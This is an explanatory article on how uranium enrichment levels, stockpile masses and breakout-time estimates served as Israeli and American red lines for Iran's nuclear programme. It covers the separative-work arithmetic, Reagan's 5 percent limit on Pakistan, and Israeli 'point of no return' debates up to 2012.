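# Iranian uranium enrichment thresholds as Israeli and American red lines

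## What enrichment percentages and stockpile limits measure

Iran's uranium enrichment has been disputed internationally since 2003, when inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which measures and reports states' declared nuclear material, began examining an unfinished enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran says the programme is civilian. Israel and the United States regard it as a route to a nuclear weapon, and for two decades they have named limits that Iran must not pass. At first the limit was zero enrichment. In 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, set it at roughly one bomb's worth of uranium enriched to 20 percent. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), capped enrichment at 3.67 percent and the stockpile at 300 kilograms. After that deal broke down, officials warned against enrichment to 90 percent,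 and since 2025 the demand has again been zero. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants in June 2025, when Iran's most highly enriched stock was at 60 percent.

Diplomats and journalists call these thresholds red lines. Since 2023, AI companies and legislatures have drawn similar lines around what AI systems can do. The Iranian lines are easier to judge because most of them are numbers (a percentage, a mass, or both), but the numbers are easy to misread.

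### Enrichment and separative work

About 0.7 percent of the atoms in natural uranium are U-235, the isotope that can sustain the chain reaction used in reactors and bombs. Nearly all the rest are U-238, which is slightly heavier and cannot sustain a chain reaction. The enrichment level is the share of U-235 atoms. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, and nuclear weapons usually contain uranium enriched to about 90 percent, known as weapons-grade. By convention, uranium below 20 percent is low-enriched (LEU) and uranium at 20 percent or above is highly enriched (HEU).

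Enriching uranium means removing U-238 so that U-235 makes up a larger share of what remains. Iran does this by feeding a gas, uranium hexafluoride (UF6), through centrifuges, cylinders that spin fast enough for the heavier molecules to move outward. Arms Control Wonk's *Bibi's Bomb* (2012), an anonymous guest post on the blog of the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, illustrates the process with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of which are U-235. Removing 860 atoms of U-238 leaves seven U-235 atoms among 140, or 5 percent, the level of reactor fuel. Removing another 105 leaves seven among 35, or 20 percent. Removing 27 more leaves seven among eight, which is close to 90 percent, the level for a bomb. Most of the U-238 is therefore removed before the uranium reaches 5 percent.

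Counting atoms overstates the case a little, as the post concedes. It assumes that the plant loses no U-235 along the way, whereas the waste stream, called the tails, always carries some off. Engineers therefore measure the effort in separative work units (SWU):

$$\mathrm{SWU} = P\,V(p) + W\,V(w) - F\,V(f), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

In this formula, *F* kilograms of feed at enrichment *f* are separated into *P* kilograms of product at *p* and *W* kilograms of tails at *w*. Mathematicians chose the weight *V* to represent the value of a kilogram of uranium at a given enrichment. It is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. The formula subtracts the value of the feed from the combined value of the product and tails. Total uranium and U-235 are both conserved (*F* = *P* + *W*, and *fF* = *pP* + *wW*), so the three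 enrichment levels determine the ratios between the three masses.

Producing one kilogram of uranium at 5 percent from natural feed at 0.711 percent, with tails at 0.3 percent, requires 11.4 kilograms of feed and leaves 10.4 kilograms of tails. The values per kilogram are 2.65 for the product, 5.77 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed. Multiplying each by its mass and subtracting the feed from the product and tails gives 7.2 SWU. A kilogram at 90 percent takes 218 kilograms of feed and 193 SWU, but it contains eighteen times as much U-235. Per kilogram of U-235 in the product, the work is 144 SWU at 5 percent and 214 SWU at 90 percent, so uranium at 5 percent has already had 67 percent of the work it needs to reach 90 percent. The following figures apply the same calculation to the levels that recur in the Iranian dispute.

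| Enrichment level | SWU per kg of U-235 in the product | Share of the work for 90 percent | Uranium that holds 25 kg of U-235 | The same as UF6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | 127 | 59% | 681 kg | about 1,010 kg |
| 5% | 144 | 67% | 500 kg | about 740 kg |
| 20% | 192 | 89% | 125 kg | about 185 kg |
| 60% | 209 | 97% | 42 kg | about 62 kg |
| 90% | 214 | 100% | 28 kg | about 41 kg |

A different assumption about the tails changes the shares by a few points, which is why Arms Control Wonk rounds them to 70 percent of the way at 5 percent enrichment and 90 percent of the way at 20 percent. The pattern stays the same, with enrichment from 20 to 90 percent taking about a ninth of the total effort and the first three percentage points above natural uranium taking more than half.

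The post also reproduces a curve of cumulative separative work that the physicist Sidney Drell and colleagues published in 1993. The curve climbs steeply, bends, and is nearly flat after about 20 percent. The 20 percent boundary between LEU and HEU is an administrative convention that happens to lie near the end of the bend, and uranium at 19 percent is physically almost the same as uranium at 21 percent. Because the curve has no step, a government that wants to stop a programme at some enrichment level has to choose that level itself.

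### Percentage and mass

An enrichment percentage measures the share of uranium that is U-235, not the amount of material. One kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent contains 0.9 kilograms of U-235 and takes less enrichment work to produce than a few hundred kilograms of ordinary reactor fuel.

The JCPOA allowed Iran to hold 300 kilograms of UF6 enriched to 3.67 percent. About two thirds of the mass of UF6 is uranium, so a stock at that limit contained some 203 kilograms of uranium, including about 7.4 kilograms of U-235. By comparison, 42 kilograms of uranium at 60 percent contains about 25 kilograms of U-235. Producing the 3.67 percent stock takes around 940 SWU of enrichment work, while producing the 60 percent stock takes more than 5,200.

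A large stockpile at lower enrichment can supply more bombs than a small one at higher enrichment. JINSA's *Blocking the Breakout* (2024), from an American advocacy institute that favours a hard line on Iran, estimated that Iran's 142.1 kilograms of uranium at 60 percent was enough for three or more bombs and its 751.3 kilograms at 20 percent enough for roughly five. The 60 percent stock held about 85 kilograms of U-235 and the 20 percent stock about 150. At 25 kilograms per bomb, 150 kilograms would be enough for six, so JINSA seems to have allowed for the U-235 that further enrichment always leaves in the tails.

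Stockpile figures also depend on whether they give the mass of uranium or of uranium hexafluoride (UF6). In 2012 the Israeli journalist Ron Ben Yishai, quoted by Arms Control Wonk, estimated that Iran needed 260 kilograms of 20 percent material to make 26 to 28 kilograms at 93 percent. The 260 kilograms would contain about 35 kilograms of U-235 if he meant UF6, or 52 if he meant uranium. The smaller figure is more likely because the final product contains only about 25 kilograms of U-235, but his sentence doesn't make the unit clear. Confusing the two units can change an estimate by about half.

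The IAEA reports the mass of Iran's uranium at each enrichment level. Its reports do not assess how close the stockpile is to a bomb, and as Arms Control Wonk notes, the agency does not presume that the programme is military. Governments, institutes and journalists estimate how close it is from the reported masses and two further quantities.

### Significant quantity and breakout time

The significant quantity is the IAEA's accounting unit for roughly one bomb's worth of material, which for HEU is 25 kilograms of contained U-235. The agency defines it as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded, including an allowance for losses during conversion and manufacture. Inspectors need such a unit to decide how often to visit a plant and how large an accounting discrepancy should concern them.

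Arms Control Wonk calls the significant quantity "off-base" as a measure of what a real first weapon needs. It judged in September 2012 that Iran probably already had enough U-235 in its 20 percent stock for a realistic device, though the stock was still short of the significant quantity, which Netanyahu seemed to be counting towards. Lewis had made the same complaint earlier that year. If the critics are right, a red line at 25 kilograms is too late, and every forecast that uses the figure overestimates the time available. The defence of the figure is that it was meant as a common measure, not a weapon design figure, and that a state that wants to rely on its first weapon may prefer to have material to spare.

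Hymans and Gratias, two political scientists, compared President Barack Obama's red line, no Iranian nuclear weapon, with Netanyahu's, no Iranian nuclear weapons capability. They found that Netanyahu's position rests on an unstated premise, which they reject, that a significant quantity of HEU is essentially equivalent to a bomb. A state that holds 25 kilograms of U-235 as gas still has to turn it into metal, build a device that works and find a way to deliver it. JINSA, which is critical of the Iranian government, cites a statement to Congress that Iran would need "several months" for assembly once it had decided to go ahead. People who draw the line at fissile material think it is the hard part of making a bomb and the part that outsiders can see. Others are willing to wait because they think Iran would still have to decide to build a bomb and make a working device.

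Breakout time, which combines all these quantities, is the estimated time a state needs to produce one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium from its existing stock and centrifuges. By a rough calculation from the table, a plant with an illustrative capacity of 5,000 SWU a year would need about thirteen months to produce 25 kilograms of U-235 at 90 percent from natural uranium. It would need about five months if it started with enough material at 3.67 percent, six weeks at 20 percent, and ten days at 60 percent. Published estimates use more careful calculations than this subtraction and can be shorter, because a state with a large stock can leave more U-235 in the tails and so do less separative work.

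The estimate is meant to show how long other governments would have between noticing and having to act. Its assumptions matter as much as its result. It assumes that the IAEA knows the whole stock, that the state has no hidden plant, and that all its centrifuges are used for the task and run without trouble. It excludes the time needed to build a weapon. Some of these assumptions make the estimate too short and others make it too long, and the errors do not necessarily cancel out.

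The American political scientist James Lebovic doubts that indicators such as enrichment levels and stockpile size deserve the weight they are given. His *Red Lines and Green Lights* (2016) compares the Iran debate with Cold War disputes over the nuclear balance, in which American analysts counted forces and loopholes but paid too little attention to the Soviet goals that determined how much those counts mattered. He sees the same preference for tangible indicators in the effort to set a red line for Iran. His criticism is fair when people treat a breakout estimate as a forecast of what Iran will do. Still, a threat has to refer to something both sides can observe, and inspectors can measure uranium but not intentions.

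### Where a line can hold

A red line is a stated limit whose crossing is supposed to bring punishment, usually force or sanctions. The phrase took on that sense in the 1970s. Such a threat also implies that the punishment will not come if the other side stays short of the limit. A government that draws a line at 90 percent enrichment therefore implies, even if unintentionally, that it will not punish enrichment to 60 percent.

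Thomas Schelling, the American economist whose books of the 1960s shaped the theory of deterrence, asked why adversaries respect some limits and not others, often without any agreement. He argued that limits hold better at places both sides find conspicuous, such as a river, a border, or the difference between no poison gas and some. Each side has to guess where the other will stop, and a conspicuous place leads them to the same guess. Once that limit gives way, neither has a good reason to expect a halt at the next unremarkable spot. Both sides understand "no gas" without explanation, but a limit of "a little gas" would leave them unsure how much is allowed.

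Red lines are hard to place on the enrichment scale because physics provides no natural boundaries above zero. Some levels still stand out more than, say, 7 or 43 percent, because 5 percent is associated with reactor fuel, 20 percent is the legal boundary between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, and 90 percent is typical of the bombs that other states have built.

Without a clear threshold, a state can advance by salami tactics, taking steps too small for any one of them to justify the threatened response. *Salami Tactics*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, traces the term to the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who boasted of slicing up his rivals. It quotes Schelling on the intruder who starts "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and then advances by imperceptible degrees. Its game-theoretic model predicts that the tactic appeals most when retaliation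 would be burdensome, when the victim could hardly reverse the step, when the step is easy to take, when the victim can be reassured about the future and when further gains are available. After each step, the state that wanted to preserve the status quo must start a fight or accept the change. The article's cases are territorial, covering the American annexation of Florida and Russia's moves into Georgia and Ukraine, but adding a few kilograms or percentage points of enrichment fits the same pattern because no single addition looks worth an air war. Arms Control Wonk interpreted Netanyahu's 2012 line the same way, arguing that he needed a distinct and recognisable point to prevent a gradual advance to weapons-grade uranium, and that its exact place mattered less.

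The political scientists Dan Altman and Nicholas Miller identified four weaknesses that a nuclear red line can have. A line is arbitrary if nothing distinguishes it from nearby alternatives. A cap of 5,000 centrifuges is arbitrary because the 5,001st changes nothing. A line is imprecise if the parties can dispute what counts as crossing it, as with the promise by Pakistan's ruler in 1984 to do nothing to embarrass the American administration. It is incomplete if a state can reach the forbidden end without crossing it. A ban on nuclear tests, for instance, still allows a state to build weapons without testing them, which Senator John Glenn accused Pakistan of doing after Israel's example. A line is unverifiable if outsiders cannot tell whether the state has crossed it. A ban on warhead design calculations has this weakness because the work needs little more than an office.

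These weaknesses come in degrees, and fixing one can make another worse. "No nuclear weapons" is about as conspicuous as a limit can be, but a state can do nearly all the preparatory work without crossing it. A ceiling in kilograms is precise and, with inspectors in place, easy to check, but it is arbitrary.

### Reagan's 5 percent limit on Pakistan

The United States had tried using an enrichment percentage as a red line with Pakistan almost twenty years before inspectors visited Iran's plant at Natanz. In 1979 the Carter administration discovered an enrichment plant at Kahuta and suspended aid to Pakistan, as the Symington amendment of 1976 required. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Pakistan became the channel for American support to the Afghan resistance, and in 1981 the Reagan administration obtained a waiver from Congress and resumed the aid. By June 1983 the administration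 had "unambiguous evidence" that Pakistan was actively pursuing a nuclear weapons programme, according to a memorandum that the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported after its release.

In 1982 Reagan warned General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, Pakistan's military ruler, that he would lose American aid if Pakistan assembled or tested a nuclear device, but the warning did not cover enrichment. By the summer of 1984 intelligence reports suggested that Kahuta would let Pakistan stockpile weapons, and Zia told the American ambassador, Deane Hinton, that his country would not enrich above 5 percent, the level of reactor fuel. American officials wanted the promise in writing but could not agree on what to threaten if he broke it.

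*The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr 2015) collects the declassified record of that argument. Officials weighed several wordings, from a warning that a breach would "have the gravest impact", which the Pentagon preferred, to a plain statement that Washington would end its security assistance. Kenneth Adelman, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted the plain statement. He argued that vague words would lead Zia to expect continued aid even as he began to stockpile weapons, that Congress would then end the aid whatever the White House wished, and that a precise threat would best protect the alliance. Other officials thought Washington would have to either accept a Pakistani bomb or end the security relationship, saw both as defeats, and thought Pakistan might get the bomb in either case.

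Reagan's letter of 12 September 1984 thanked Zia for his assurances "that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above the five per cent level", as quoted by the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune (2015). Reagan wrote that enriching above that level would have the same significance as the other activities the two men had discussed, and the same implications for their security relationship. He did not mention ending aid, and Hinton's draft talking points for delivering the letter contained no penalties.

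Zia replied in November that Pakistan had no intention of making a nuclear device and enriched uranium only for research and fuel technology. He did not address the 5 percent request, and he doubted the value of unilateral gestures because India had turned down his proposals for reciprocal inspections. National Security Council staff found the letter disappointing and wanted to press for something verifiable. Both their memorandum and a deputy national security adviser's notes on his talk with the State Department mistakenly give the limit as 3 percent. In March 1985 the administration notified Congress that it would supply Pakistan with 500 Sidewinder missiles.

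Over the next two years the evidence of a breach grew. In May 1986 Representative Stephen Solarz told Pakistani officials that Kahuta was making weapons-grade uranium and asked for independent verification. They denied the claim and called verification an intrusion on their sovereignty. The following month Adelman wrote to the White House that Zia "has lied to us again" about the 5 percent level. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* made the memorandum public. In July 1987 customs agents arrested a Pakistani national, Arshad Pervez, who was trying to buy a special steel for centrifuges. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) includes the record of a later exchange in Islamabad, in which Under Secretary of State Michael Armacost told Zia that according to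 American information "enrichment levels above 90 have been achieved at Kahuta". Zia laughed and said that the United States would have to accept his word.

By the standards of Altman and Miller, this was not an especially bad line. It was a precise number at a recognisable place, the upper end of reactor fuel. It was hard to verify without inspectors at Kahuta, but American intelligence detected the breach. Washington lacked the will to impose a penalty. The CIA had argued in September 1985 that ending aid would lead Zia to reduce his support for the Afghan resistance and speed up the nuclear work, and might even bring him down, so punishment would have sacrificed the main American objective in the region and perhaps not slowed the bomb. Adelman replied that each unpunished breach taught Zia that he could lie with impunity. The documents bear out both the CIA's fears and Adelman's, and neither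 policy was fully tried.

Congress tried to take the choice away from the president. The Solarz amendment of 1985 required an end to aid for governments that smuggled American nuclear technology, and the Pressler amendment of the same year required the president to certify annually that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. Neither law mentioned 5 percent. Representative James Leach said in 1987 that the Solarz amendment put the administration "so much on the spot that a national security waiver is virtually inevitable". Reagan cited national security in declining to invoke the amendment over the Pervez case, and certified again that Pakistan had no device. Washington cut off military aid in 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan and six years after Zia's assurance to Hinton.

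## From no enrichment to 20 percent, 2003 to mid-2012

In August 2002, an exiled Iranian opposition group disclosed that Iran was building a secret plant at Natanz, and IAEA inspectors went there the following February. According to *Will Israel Attack Iran*, a 2012 American magazine article, they were surprised to find Iran well on its way to completing the nuclear fuel cycle, the series of steps that turns mined uranium into material for a reactor or a bomb. Most of the later argument concerned two of these steps. Iran was preparing to convert uranium into UF6 gas at Isfahan and planned to enrich the gas at Natanz.

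Neither activity is illegal in itself. Iran belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Germany, Japan and the Netherlands all enrich uranium under inspection. Iran drew objections because it had hidden its centrifuge work for some eighteen years, and because centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make weapons-grade uranium.

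### The demand for zero

Britain, France and Germany asked Iran to stop enrichment while they negotiated, and in October 2003 their foreign ministers flew to Tehran and obtained a promise to suspend it. The two sides had not agreed on what the suspension covered. Iran told the IAEA that it would resume making and testing centrifuges from 29 June 2004, and Carnegie Endowment (2004) reported that a conversion test that summer had yielded 30 to 35 kilograms of UF6. The three governments accused Iran of reneging, according to the South African Mail & Guardian, and the deal collapsed. That September the IAEA's governing board called for a freeze on all enrichment work, which Fox News reported included conversion.

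Under a second agreement, in November 2004, Iran would temporarily suspend all enrichment activity while the parties negotiated over its long-term programme. In return, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, it would receive technology, trade and security incentives. The Europeans hoped to make the suspension permanent, but Iranian diplomats said they would never give up what they regarded as a sovereign right.

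The Bush administration stayed out of these talks and doubted they would work. In February 2004 President George W. Bush asked the countries that sell nuclear technology not to sell enrichment equipment to any state that did not already have a full-scale working plant. In May 2006 his secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, offered to join the European talks if Iran suspended enrichment first. Iran refused because it would have had to concede the main issue before negotiating.

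Bush worried about what Iran might learn as well as what it might stockpile, and he said in 2007 that other countries ought to stop Iran from having the knowledge needed to make a nuclear weapon. If that knowledge is the danger, the first few hundred centrifuges matter more than the next few thousand, which is the best argument for a limit of zero. In 2005 Iran was having trouble running cascades, the linked groups of centrifuges through which the gas passes in turn. Michael Herzog, an Israeli general and former aide to the defence minister, warned in *The Ticking Clock toward a Nuclear Iran* (2005) that if the Europeans let Iran keep even a "symbolic" number of machines, it could work out its technical problems under cover of international approval. He thought it would then be easier for Iran to build a hidden plant, and much harder for anyone to stop it.

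The demand became formal international policy after the European talks broke down. The IAEA board reported Iran to the United Nations Security Council in February 2006. The Council demanded in July that Iran suspend all enrichment and imposed its first sanctions in December. By June 2010 it had passed six resolutions on the subject, none of which authorised force.

### The "point of no return"

Israel supported the demand for zero enrichment, but its officials also spoke of a "point of no return", when it would be too late, and disagreed about where it lay. In September 2004 the national security adviser, Giora Eiland, said that Iran would reach it by November, although military officials had previously said 2005, according to Enav's Associated Press report *Israel* (2004). A month later, in the Los Angeles Times article *Israel May Have Iran in Its Sights*, the Israeli analyst Gerald Steinberg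 put the probable line much further along, at the ability to produce kilograms of bomb-grade uranium.

An American embassy cable of March 2005, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Leaked Cables on Israel* (2005), gives the definitions that officials used in private. Defence Minister Shaul Mofaz placed the point at the operation of the enrichment cycle. Meir Dagan, the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, placed it where Iran would no longer need outside help to complete enrichment. An official of the Israel Atomic Energy Commission placed it at the running of a centrifuge cascade, an event that inspectors could have dated. Estimates of when Iran would reach the point ranged from within a year, according to Mofaz, to early 2007, according to the head of research in military intelligence. A foreign ministry official recalled that Israeli assessments in 1993 had predicted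 an Iranian bomb by 1998 at the latest.

Public statements were even looser. Dawn's *Mossad chief sees a nuclear Iran* (2005) reported that in late January 2005 Dagan told the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, that Iran would reach the point of no return by the end of the year. In London that week, Mofaz said that Iran was less than a year from enriching uranium, which The Independent quoted him as calling the point of no return. Dawn's *Iran at the point of no return* (2005) quoted a transcript in which he told French legislators in Paris that Iran had already reached it.

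Iran began with conversion, announcing on 8 August 2005 that it would restart the Isfahan plant. In the preceding week, according to the Los Angeles Times (2005), the Europeans had struggled to decide whether Tehran had lost interest in their incentives or was holding out for better ones. They broke off the talks, and in September the IAEA board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. By December Iran had converted 40 tons of natural uranium, according to Yuval Steinitz, the chairman of the Knesset's foreign affairs and defence committee, who told Israel National News that it was "more than half-way there". Conversion changes uranium's chemical form but not its isotopic composition, so Iran had not started the separative work. If Steinitz's 40 tons referred to the mass of uranium, Iran had enough feed for about six bombs.

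In Foreign Policy's *Red Lines in the Sand*, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison listed uranium conversion first among the red lines from which Israel had retreated. That is hard to reconcile with Israeli officials' statements in 2004 and 2005, which mostly named enrichment as the threshold. The explicit limit on conversion came from the Europeans, as part of the suspension agreement.

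On 13 December 2005 the Israeli chief of staff, Dan Halutz, told Steinitz's committee that the point of no return would come by March. AFP's *Iran At Nuclear Point Of No-Return By March Says Israel* (2005) quotes him as saying that Iran planned to start enriching uranium that month. He also said the bomb could be ready at any time between 2007 and 2015. Steinitz replied that this was "like saying nothing". He also objected to the phrase "point of no return", arguing that outsiders could stop such a programme at any stage, and said Halutz had agreed to drop it.

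On 11 April 2006 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad announced that Iran had enriched uranium to about 3.5 percent in a cascade of 164 centrifuges at Natanz. Halutz's estimate had been off by only weeks, and by Mofaz's definition Iran had now passed the point. In May the head of Israeli military intelligence, Amos Yadlin, told the Knesset committee that Iran would have nuclear bombs by 2010, according to OODA Loop (2006). American intelligence was less alarmed. In February the director of national intelligence had judged that Iran would probably be able to produce a weapon "within the next decade", and a witness before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that year expected serious technical hurdles before Iran could make uranium in quantity.

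Ehud Olmert, who had succeeded Ariel Sharon as prime minister, now moved the line in an interview with CNN (2006) on 21 May. He said the point that mattered was the "technological threshold", beyond which Iran could have a bomb within six or eight months of deciding to, and that Iran was months away from it. Asked about a pre-emptive strike, he answered, "I don't think that we have come close to even considering it." He explained that when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, it had believed nobody else saw the danger, whereas this time America and Europe were leading the effort.

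In Allison's account in Foreign Policy, Olmert's new limit was enrichment "beyond a limited number of cascades", with no figure given. That November Olmert supported a compromise that would stop Iran short of the threshold, but he doubted that Iran would accept one unless it had reason to be afraid, according to Benhorin in *Olmert*. When Ahmadinejad claimed in April 2007 that Iran could enrich on an industrial scale, Olmert said he did not believe it, and Ynet's *Missile raid would hit Iran nuclear plans* quotes him as wanting to give the sanctions time. By 2008 Iran had installed around 3,300 centrifuges at Natanz, according to a count from Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, cited in Hirschberg's *Olmert on Iran*. That was twenty times the number Iran had used for its first success. Olmert declined to "argue over details" and repeated that Iran would not be nuclear.

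In March 2009 Yadlin told the cabinet that Iran had "crossed the technological threshold", The Jerusalem Post reported. In July Uzi Arad, national security adviser to the new prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, returned to the older phrase, "point of no return". He defined it as the point at which Iran had everything it needed to make fissile material without outsiders, and said that "Iran is now there", though Inter Press Service also quotes him as saying it was "more or less there". In December, however, the defence minister, Ehud Barak, told the Knesset committee that Iran was moving quickly towards the point of no return, according to *Israel Says Iran Close to Nuclear Capability* (Berger, 2009).

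As a red line, the phrase had most of the defects that Altman and Miller describe. Mastery of a technology has no definite date, outsiders cannot verify it, and nobody had said what would happen when Iran achieved it. Iran did face penalties as its programme advanced. The Security Council imposed sanctions after the first enrichment and tightened them as Iran installed more centrifuges. *Will Israel Attack Iran* recounts that Sharon gave Dagan the task of ending the programme in 2004, and covert action went on throughout. Stuxnet, a computer worm that American journalists later traced to the United States and Israel, wrecked perhaps a thousand centrifuges at Natanz around the end of 2009. The Israeli nuclear specialist Ephraim Asculai therefore goes too far in *Can a Red Line be Drawn on Iran?* (2012) when he writes that governments had defined such lines and then let Iran cross them "without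 any action taken" except words. But secret penalties are poor deterrents, because the target cannot connect a failed centrifuge with a particular line.

### Forbidden on paper, tolerated in practice

Throughout these years the United States, the Europeans, Russia and China officially insisted that Iran suspend all enrichment, but after 2006 Iran never did. In practice, governments came to tolerate enrichment without announcing it. Sanctions were mild at first because Russia and China would accept nothing harsher, and the governments that wanted more did not think reactor-grade enrichment worth a war. American forces were already fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. In November 2007 the American intelligence agencies published their judgement, with "high confidence", that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003 and, with "moderate confidence", that it had not resumed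 the programme by mid-2007. After that it was harder still to present a plant making reactor-grade uranium as a reason to attack.

The argument that a suspension would keep Iran from learning to enrich also weakened as Iran installed more cascades. ElBaradei said in May 2007 that events had overtaken one purpose of the suspension because Iran now knew how to enrich. In 2008 the negotiating powers offered to add no new sanctions during six weeks of preliminary talks if Iran added no new centrifuges. They were asking Iran to stop expanding enrichment before any halt. That year two analysts in the United States, Lieven and Parsi, argued openly that the bottom line should move from "no uranium enrichment" to "no nuclear weapon", a limit based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that Russia, China and India could also support. Others looked for a limit between the two. A working paper from the Council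 on Foreign Relations examined where limited enrichment became robust enough to make Iran capable of building a bomb, but recommended no particular line.

Yadlin thought Iran was exploiting this gap deliberately. In March 2009 he told the Knesset committee that Tehran was working slowly to avoid giving other countries a reason to punish it, The Jerusalem Post reported. By then Iran had made about a tonne of low-enriched UF6. At 3.5 percent enrichment, that contains roughly 24 kilograms of U-235, close to a significant quantity if Iran were to enrich it further. No government had named that amount of reactor-grade uranium as a limit, and no crisis followed.

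### Why Iran went to 20 percent

The Tehran Research Reactor, which the United States supplied in the 1960s, makes medical isotopes and runs on fuel enriched to just under 20 percent. By 2009 the fuel that Argentina had provided was running low, and Iran asked the IAEA for help in buying more. The Obama administration saw a chance to get most of Iran's low-enriched uranium out of the country. Under a plan that negotiators worked out in October, Iran would send 1,200 kilograms of it abroad, Russia would enrich it to the level the reactor needed, and France would make it into fuel.

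The exchange appealed to Washington because it would have left Iran without enough material for a bomb for about a year. Iran would have received fuel and something close to recognition of its enrichment, since the plan used uranium that the Security Council had forbidden it to make and did not require it to stop. Iran's negotiators accepted the idea in principle, but Ahmadinejad's rivals at home argued that Iran would be giving up its main bargaining asset in return for a promise. Iran then proposed to hand over the uranium only on its own soil and only in exchange for finished fuel. That would have kept the stockpile in Iran during the months when the other side wanted it gone, and the talks failed.

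On 9 February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to 20 percent itself, in one cascade at Natanz. In May Brazil and Turkey revived the swap, still for 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. By then Iran had more than two tonnes and said it would keep enriching to 20 percent. The Americans rejected the exchange because it would no longer achieve what they had wanted, and the Security Council passed its sixth resolution in June.

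Critics did not believe the medical explanation. The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs, an Israeli institute sympathetic to Netanyahu's view, noted that the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation had acknowledged having enough 20 percent uranium for at least seven years, and that Iran kept producing it. It also noted that Russia fuelled the one power reactor that Iran's earlier 3.5 percent uranium was supposed to supply. The civilian case still had some basis, because the Tehran research reactor needed fuel and Iran loaded a first home-made fuel rod into it in February 2012.

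By May 2012 Iran had produced only about 146 kilograms of UF6 at 20 percent, compared with more than six tonnes at up to 5 percent. The 20 percent material held less U-235 than one significant quantity, but about nine tenths of the enrichment work needed for a bomb had already been done. By that arithmetic, enriching it the rest of the way would take about a quarter as long as starting from 3.67 percent. The British foreign secretary, William Hague, gave a more cautious estimate, cited by the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs, that 20 percent material halved the time for the last step. On either estimate, a smaller plant would be enough for that step and would be easier to hide.

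It was also unclear how far Iran would raise its enrichment level. The level used for reactor fuel had been an understandable stopping point, and once Iran passed it, there was no other civilian level close by. Iranians had begun to talk of nuclear-powered submarines and ships, which can use uranium enriched well beyond 20 percent. Asculai thought that by raising the subject, Iran was already trying to discredit 20 percent as a limit.

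### A weapon or the ability to build one

Barack Obama promised during his 2008 campaign to do everything in his power to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, and his officials repeated the pledge in office without defining what "acquiring" one meant. They came closest at a Senate hearing on 31 January 2012, where James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that enrichment to 90 percent would be "a pretty good indicator" of Iran's seriousness. David Petraeus, the director of the CIA, called enrichment to weapons grade a "tell-tale indicator". Tandler (2012), in *The Thin Red Line*, inferred that the administration would tolerate any enrichment below 90 percent, whatever its pace and scale, even if it went against IAEA resolutions. Leon Panetta, the defence secretary, had just said that intelligence did not show an Iranian decision to build a weapon, which implied that nothing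 Iran was then doing crossed the line.

Tandler also doubted the threat behind it, because the administration had plainly threatened force over the Strait of Hormuz but chose not to over nuclear weapons. When Iran talked of closing the strait, the sea passage for much of the world's oil, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Martin Dempsey, said the United States would "take action and reopen the strait". On nuclear weapons, he said America was determined to keep Iran from getting them, "but that doesn't mean dropping bombs necessarily".

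There were reasons for the vagueness. Lebovic warns that a government that names an exact limit shows the other side how close it may safely come, and may then have to fight mainly to protect its own credibility. He also thinks the administration had not decided what kind of Iranian programme it could accept. Some Americans thought even Obama's line went too far. In early 2012 a group of former military and intelligence officials bought a newspaper advertisement urging him to stick to his red line of preventing a nuclear Iran. The Nation's *Obama’s Dangerous ‘Red Line’ on Iran* criticised them for accepting any line at all, and pointed out that one signatory, the former CIA analyst Paul Pillar, had himself argued that the conjectured results of an Iranian bomb did not justify a war.

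Israel's red line was Iran's capability to build a weapon, and its disagreement with the United States predated Obama's presidency. When Bush met Sharon in April 2005, their governments had different timelines because, as Herzog explained, they were counting towards different events. Israel estimated that Iran would master enrichment in six to twelve months. American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran was at least five years from having enough material for a first bomb, and most American policymakers believed they might still stop the programme at that late stage.

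### The zone of immunity

That confidence depended on the capabilities of American aircraft. In 2004 Ephraim Kam, the deputy head of an Israeli research centre, told the Los Angeles Times that an attack would have to hit at least three or four sites, and that hitting fewer might delay Iran by no more than a year or two and could be worse than doing nothing. Israeli officers considered the United States far better equipped for such an attack. In the 2005 cable in the Jewish Virtual Library, a senior Israeli intelligence officer admitted that Israel did not know where all the targets were.

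The plant at Fordow made this difference urgent. Iran built it inside a mountain near Qom, under about 80 metres of rock, and admitted its existence to the IAEA in September 2009, days before Obama and the leaders of Britain and France revealed it publicly. In January 2012 Iran began enriching to 20 percent there. The United States had developed a bomb of more than 13 tonnes for such targets, but Israel had neither the bomb nor the heavy bombers needed to carry it.

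In November 2011 Barak told CNN that Iran was entering a "zone of immunity" by duplicating its facilities and spreading them over more sites, and that within about three quarters of a year nobody would be able to do anything practical about it. In this zone, an attack would no longer do enough damage to be worth making, and Iran would reach that point for Israel well before it did for the United States. The Israeli limit therefore did not depend on enrichment level, since Iran could enter the zone without enriching beyond 20 percent, by moving centrifuges from Natanz to Fordow. If Israel waited for the 90 percent signal that Clapper had described, it would lose its own chance to act and have to rely on an American president. Herzog later summarized Israel's argument to Washington as being that Iran must not go on developing threshold capabilities while immune from attack, or choose the conditions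 for its own breakthrough.

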